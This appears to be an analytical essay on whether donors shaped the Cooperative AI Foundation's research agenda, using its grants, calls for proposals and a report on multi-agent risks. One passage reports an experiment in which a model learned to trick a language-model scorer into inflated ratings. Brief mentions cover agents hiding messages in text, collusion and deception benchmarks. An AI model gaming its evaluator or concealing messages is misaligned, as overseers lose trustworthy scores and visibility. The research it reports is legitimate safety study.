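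The donors did create an institution. Dafoe and his co-authors described cooperative AI as a bet that researchers in separate areas would benefit from talking to one another. They had already held one workshop without Macroscopic's money, but regular retreats, summer schools and grants need staff and a budget. The researchers then took a large part in running the new organisation. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, its trustees and advisers include five of the paper's eight authors: Dafoe, Graepel, Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes and Kate Larson.

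### Where the two missions meet

CLR's mission is to prevent s-risks. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has a broader mission that does not mention suffering, but in its 2024 accounts it describes a future in which "we avoid the worst cooperation failures involving AI". This overlaps with CLR's mission because a suffering-focused donor can take "worst" to include an AI system carrying out a monstrous threat. Other readers will probably think of war, which CAIF gives as an example of a cooperation failure, along with climate change.

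CAIF shares CLR's worry about threats, but did not necessarily get it from CLR. GovAI's paper already had a section on coercion, which it defined as using threats or force to get something from another party. Dafoe and his co-authors also raised the dual-use problem, and asked whether researchers could favour the kinds of commitment that help cooperation more, such as contracts that several parties sign together.

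However, they were more optimistic than a suffering-focused donor would be. They hypothesized that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to make the world better off. One of their arguments was that gains in coercive skill largely cancel out, much as two chess players who both train hard remain evenly matched. They conceded that this argument works best for coercion that only moves wealth from one party to another. For destructive coercion, they relied on deterrence, noting that nuclear weapons had not led to more destruction because leaders who had them became more careful.

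Someone worried about s-risks would object that average behaviour matters less than rare failures. If better skills made agents carry out threats a tenth as often, but each threat carried out did a hundred times as much damage, the expected harm would be ten times greater despite the improved deterrence. CAIF's preference for research that helps cooperation more than coercion is a little more cautious than the paper's hypothesis. CLR may have contributed to that caution, since two of its researchers gave CAIF's seminar on the subject, but the paper had raised the same question a year earlier.

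### What CAIF paid for

If the donors had steered the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) towards research on extortion and conflict, its grants should show it. CAIF listed 12 grants in December 2024 and added five in July 2025. The table sorts them by the main subject of CAIF's summaries. It converts Swedish kronor at ten to the dollar and other currencies at the rates used for the CLR Fund.

| Main subject | Grants | Approximate total | Share of money |
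|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion, spite or international conflict | 3 | $194,000 | 5% |
| Bargaining, commitment or catastrophic failures of cooperation | 5 | $1,438,000 | 39% |
| Other research on cooperation | 9 | $2,055,000 | 56% |

The 5% went to three projects. Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University is developing ways to measure AI systems' ability to coerce, Mia Taylor at CLR is studying spite, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute is examining how interacting AI agents could affect international security.

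The middle row includes FOCAL, along with an MIT contest that tested bargaining and commitment, a benchmark for how language models negotiate and deceive, and two Harvard projects. One of the Harvard projects aims to help negotiators in humanitarian crises. In the other, one agent commits to a strategy first to get the others to cooperate.

The remaining nine projects are further from the donors' original concern. One combines the preferences of many people into a single policy for an AI system. In another, volunteers watch simulated agents and judge whether they are helping or hindering each other. A third studies when large groups of learning agents start to cooperate without being designed to.

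Other people might sort the projects differently. FOCAL's work is very general, and moving it to the bottom row would cut the middle row's share from 39% to 25%. The summaries also describe what researchers planned to do, and a project on understanding intentions could turn out to be useful for detecting threats. But no reasonable sorting would make extortion the main subject of the portfolio.

The timing also counts against the idea that donors steered the research. All three projects in the top row are from the 2025 list, and none of the first 12 grants had coercion, spite or war as its main subject. Ruairi Donnelly was a trustee throughout that earlier period, so if he wanted CAIF to fund research on threats, the grants do not reflect it. However, a funder can choose only among the proposals it gets, and CAIF has not published the topics of the applications it rejected. The grants may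 therefore reflect what researchers wanted to do more than what CAIF wanted them to do.

Calls for proposals are better evidence of what a funder wants. In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) deliberately kept its scope as broad as it could. The following year's call, *Research Grants 2025* (2025), required applicants to choose from a list of research areas. CAIF wrote that the most important failures of cooperation arise between agents with different objectives, and gave research on avoiding "the most severe kinds of conflict involving AI systems" as an example of work it wanted. It was less interested in narrower applications such as coordinating driverless cars.

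CAIF's two top priorities for 2025 were close to the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) view of the problem. They were to evaluate the "cooperation-relevant capabilities" and "propensities" of AI systems, meaning what the systems can do and what they tend to do. In late 2022 CLR had told donors that it was building tests of "cooperation-relevant behaviors" in language models and planning an agenda for assessing "cooperation-relevant capabilities". The shared wording suggests that ideas had passed between the two organisations, which had plenty of opportunities to exchange them. But testing language models had become popular throughout AI safety by then, and Dafoe and his co-authors had asked in 2020 for more research on agents with mixed motives, so the similar wording can't show who influenced whom.

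CAIF's interests have since broadened again. In the summer of 2026, its blog covered AI for democracy, AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, recent safety incidents, and how to run competitions that don't reward spite. When CAIF advertised for a chief executive that spring, it wrote that even its "foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means may need to evolve". A charity that its donors had directed to study extortion would be unlikely to give a new leader so much freedom.

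The $10 million call of June 2026 is further still from the donors' concerns. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists four priorities:

- realistic test environments for groups of agents
- the science of how networks of agents behave
- protocols for identity, reputation and commitment
- ways to monitor and control large populations of agents

None of the four is about threats, though work on commitment could help with them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* names three papers that inspired the call, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the foundation itself. It also lists 13 earlier works that those papers build on, starting with one by Marvin Minsky from 1986. Clifton's agenda is just one of the 13, as is Dafoe's. Schmidt Sciences manages the call, and each partner can set its own conditions for the projects it funds, which leaves Macroscopic with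 even less say.

### The report on multi-agent risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), CAIF's most ambitious publication, describes what could go wrong when many AI agents interact. Lewis Hammond, CAIF's research director, led a group of 44 authors. CAIF researchers organised the project after talks with the British government's AI safety body in 2023, so a government as well as a donor had shown interest in the subject.

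The paper describes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. The worst outcome in Clifton's threat game is a conflict by this definition, and so is overfishing by competing fleets. Collusion is cooperation that nobody else wants, such as companies' pricing programs keeping prices high.

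The authors then identify seven factors that make such failures more likely, such as private information, difficulty making commitments, and feedback loops between systems that adapt to each other. Altogether they list 33 specific problems under the ten headings. Two are about extortion, and several others, including bargaining, military uses and mistaken commitments, are close to CLR's interests. Most of the 33 have little to do with threats. They include errors that spread through a network, agents that hide messages in ordinary text, and swarms of agents that attack a computer system together.

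People with ties to the donors wrote much of the material closest to the donors' concerns. Clifton, then at CLR, led the conflict section with Hughes and Leibo of Google DeepMind. Caspar Oesterheld, whom the CLR Fund had supported as a student, co-led the section on commitment and trust. Michael Wellman, who received the fund's largest grant, led the section on private information, which covers bargaining. Seven of the 44 authors, including Wellman, had also received grants from CAIF. However, seven authors worked at Google DeepMind, and only Clifton listed CLR as an affiliation.

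These ties are ambiguous because funders and report writers looking for experts on bargaining will often find the same people. Wellman had worked in the field for a long time before anyone in the network paid him. Unusual ideas are better evidence of influence than shared names. On conflict, Hammond and colleagues list six research directions. Many specialists might have suggested most of them, such as establishing trust and governing agents. The sixth is evidential reasoning, which the CLR Fund had paid Arif Ahmed to study in 2019. Few people outside this network would have thought to include it, which makes it the clearest sign in the report of the network's particular interests.

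The authors' three new experiments suggest less donor influence, since none involved threats or bargaining. Each covered an area where the authors could find neither a good historical example nor an existing result.

In the first, the researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American rules for making way for an ambulance and another on Indian rules. The American copy learned to pull over to the right and the Indian copy to the left. Together they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, while untrained copies blocked it twice.

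In the second experiment, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite each of 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the story. Its accuracy gradually fell over successive rewrites.

In the third, the researchers trained a small model on texts mentioning that certain phrases can trick a language model, then asked it to write film reviews that would score highly. When the expected scorer was another language model, it tricked the scorer about 4% of the time and got 1,000 points on a ten-point scale. It made no attempts when the expected scorer was a human. The number of attempts rose quickly when the researchers used the scores to train it further.

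These experiments are about accidents, errors and cheating, which would interest any AI safety funder. The existing example closest to the donors' concern is a case study of "dead hands", systems that retaliate automatically even if a country's leaders are gone.

Hammond and colleagues add that the report does not necessarily reflect the views of CAIF, its trustees or its funders. This disclaimer makes clear who is responsible for the contents, but not whether the funders influenced them. A donor can affect a report without reading it, by having paid for the careers of some of its authors.

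### Did the field grow?

Counting papers on cooperative AI would be a misleading way to measure the donors' influence. Researchers studied negotiation and multi-agent learning under other names long before 2020, and a grant programme gives them a reason to call that work cooperative AI. The subject was also growing without CAIF's help. Dafoe and his co-authors wrote in 2020 that multi-agent research had "exploded" over the previous two decades, so any increase since then has to be compared with growth that was already rapid.

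CAIF's own figures show little growth in attendance at its summer school. Around 50 people came in 2023 and 46 in 2024. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025) reports more than 65, but its *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) reports 45. CAIF decides how many places to offer, so these numbers reflect its plans and budget more than demand.

CAIF's contests attracted more people. The 2023 contest drew 672 entries from 117 teams, and the 2024 contest drew 878 entries from 197 participants, although only 15 of those beat the strongest baseline agent. Both contests used software that Google DeepMind researchers had built, and CAIF brought in people to use it. The two organizations have broadly worked together in this way.

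The grants were small by the standards of AI research. If one researcher costs £75,000 a year, the 17 grants pay for about 39 years of work, or five to six people at a time from 2021 to 2027. Macroscopic's own $3 million for FOCAL would nearly double that number. That many researchers would be a tiny share of the staff at a large AI company, but they could make a real difference in a specialised area with few people.

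CAIF asks how much of the work in each proposal would happen anyway, and it avoids research with commercial value because other funders would probably pay for it. That is a sensible rule, but CAIF doesn't report what its grantees would have done without the money.

The best clue comes from Oxford, where a CAIF grant of £166,370 helped Jakob Foerster's new laboratory hire its first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt. CAIF writes that this helped the lab to "scale faster", which implies the lab would have grown anyway, only later. By 2025 Schroeder de Witt thanked six funders, including CAIF, the British government, OpenAI and Schmidt Futures, so it is hard to tell which of them a given paper depended on.

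Participants' opinions are encouraging but weak evidence. Tilli reports that most participants in CAIF's 2024 retreat for senior researchers said it had led to new collaborations. But people are likely to be optimistic just after three enjoyable days in California with their colleagues, and some of them would have met at conferences anyway.

CAIF could get better evidence from its PhD fellowship. It judged about 30% of the 150 applications (about 45) relevant and of high quality, and offered places to 16 people. It could compare those 16 with the other 29 or so. If most of the others are still working on cooperative AI in five years, the fellowship changed little. If most have moved to other subjects while the fellows have stayed, the fellowship probably made a difference, though CAIF would have to allow for the fact that it presumably chose the most committed applicants.

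New funders are another sign of growth. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (2026) lists SFF and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund among the backers of a programme in South Africa. The partners in the $10 million call are much larger. CAIF may have persuaded some of them, but a simpler explanation is that companies have begun to deploy large numbers of AI agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) presents the call as a response to a "new era" after a decade of work on individual models. If these funders would have arrived in 2026 anyway, Macroscopic's contribution was to start five years earlier.

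### Was money the bottleneck?

A donor makes the most difference when researchers have good projects but no funding. Researchers may have been in that position in 2023, when the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) awarded well over its target, but they were not in 2024. Cecilia Elena Tilli, who runs CAIF's grant programme, wrote in the foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024) that CAIF had used less than half of that year's grant budget.

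A large majority of the applications were outside CAIF's scope, and many of the rest did not fit its priorities. CAIF funded none of them without conditions or revisions, and several applicants whom it had encouraged to improve their proposals never resubmitted. Tilli mostly blamed CAIF for failing to explain what it wanted. CAIF was also short of staff time and had to hire extra reviewers to handle the volume.

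One possible explanation is that CAIF first funded established researchers who had suitable projects ready, then ran out of them. If so, another million dollars would have done little in 2024, but training new people might do a lot a few years later. CAIF's fellowships, summer schools and early-career grants fit this explanation. But whether good proposals are scarce also depends on the funder's standards, and another funder might have supported twenty of the same applications.

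The shortage of excellent proposals gave researchers more power over topics, because CAIF had less room to pick the proposals closest to its own interests. In 2024 CAIF relied on outside advisers for the key recommendations, but found that they were often too busy to give the work steady attention. From 2025 its own staff made the recommendations, and the advisers checked their decisions. This change, along with a narrower call for proposals, gave CAIF more control over its topics. The first grants on coercion and spite came at the same time, but the added control went to CAIF's employees, not to Macroscopic.

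### The case for paying for shared aims

The donors may never have needed to steer the research. They could get some of the research they wanted by funding a programme that many others also wanted, as Open Philanthropy had urged EAF to do in 2019. The table of grants allows a rough estimate of what such a donor gets.

A donor who cares only about preventing threats and conflict might value research in the top row in full, research in the middle row at half its cost and everything else at a tenth. Each dollar would then be worth about 30 cents to that donor, and if the rest of CAIF's spending is equally useful, the full $15 million would be worth $4.5 million. With harsher weights of 100%, 20% and nothing, each dollar would be worth 13 cents, and the full amount about $2 million.

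The figure of 13 cents on the dollar is low and rests on guessed weights, but the donor could not simply have spent the $15 million on threats instead. The CLR Fund, which was free to be much more selective, found only about $1.6 million of grants to make in more than seven years, on all subjects. When a field has so few specialists, a donor can achieve more with a broad programme that is partly useful than with a narrow one that can't spend its money. A broad programme also attracts researchers who would never apply to a fund for preventing astronomical suffering, and some of them may later take an interest in threats.

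The weakness of this approach is that it leaves out whatever the others don't share. None of CAIF's 17 grant summaries mentions surrogate goals, the proposal to give AI systems a harmless extra goal for others to threaten. CLR and people close to it still do most of the work on that idea. Macroscopic could accept this because it was funding both CAIF, for research that almost anyone might want, and CLR, for research that only people worried about s-risks would want.

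Macroscopic also influenced the research by choosing one programme over others, which a list of grants wouldn't show. In 2021 it could have given $15 million to another part of AI safety, such as the study of how individual models work. It chose Dafoe's programme, whose central problem was already how agents with different interests can avoid hurting each other. A donor who chooses a programme that carefully has much less need to interfere with it later.
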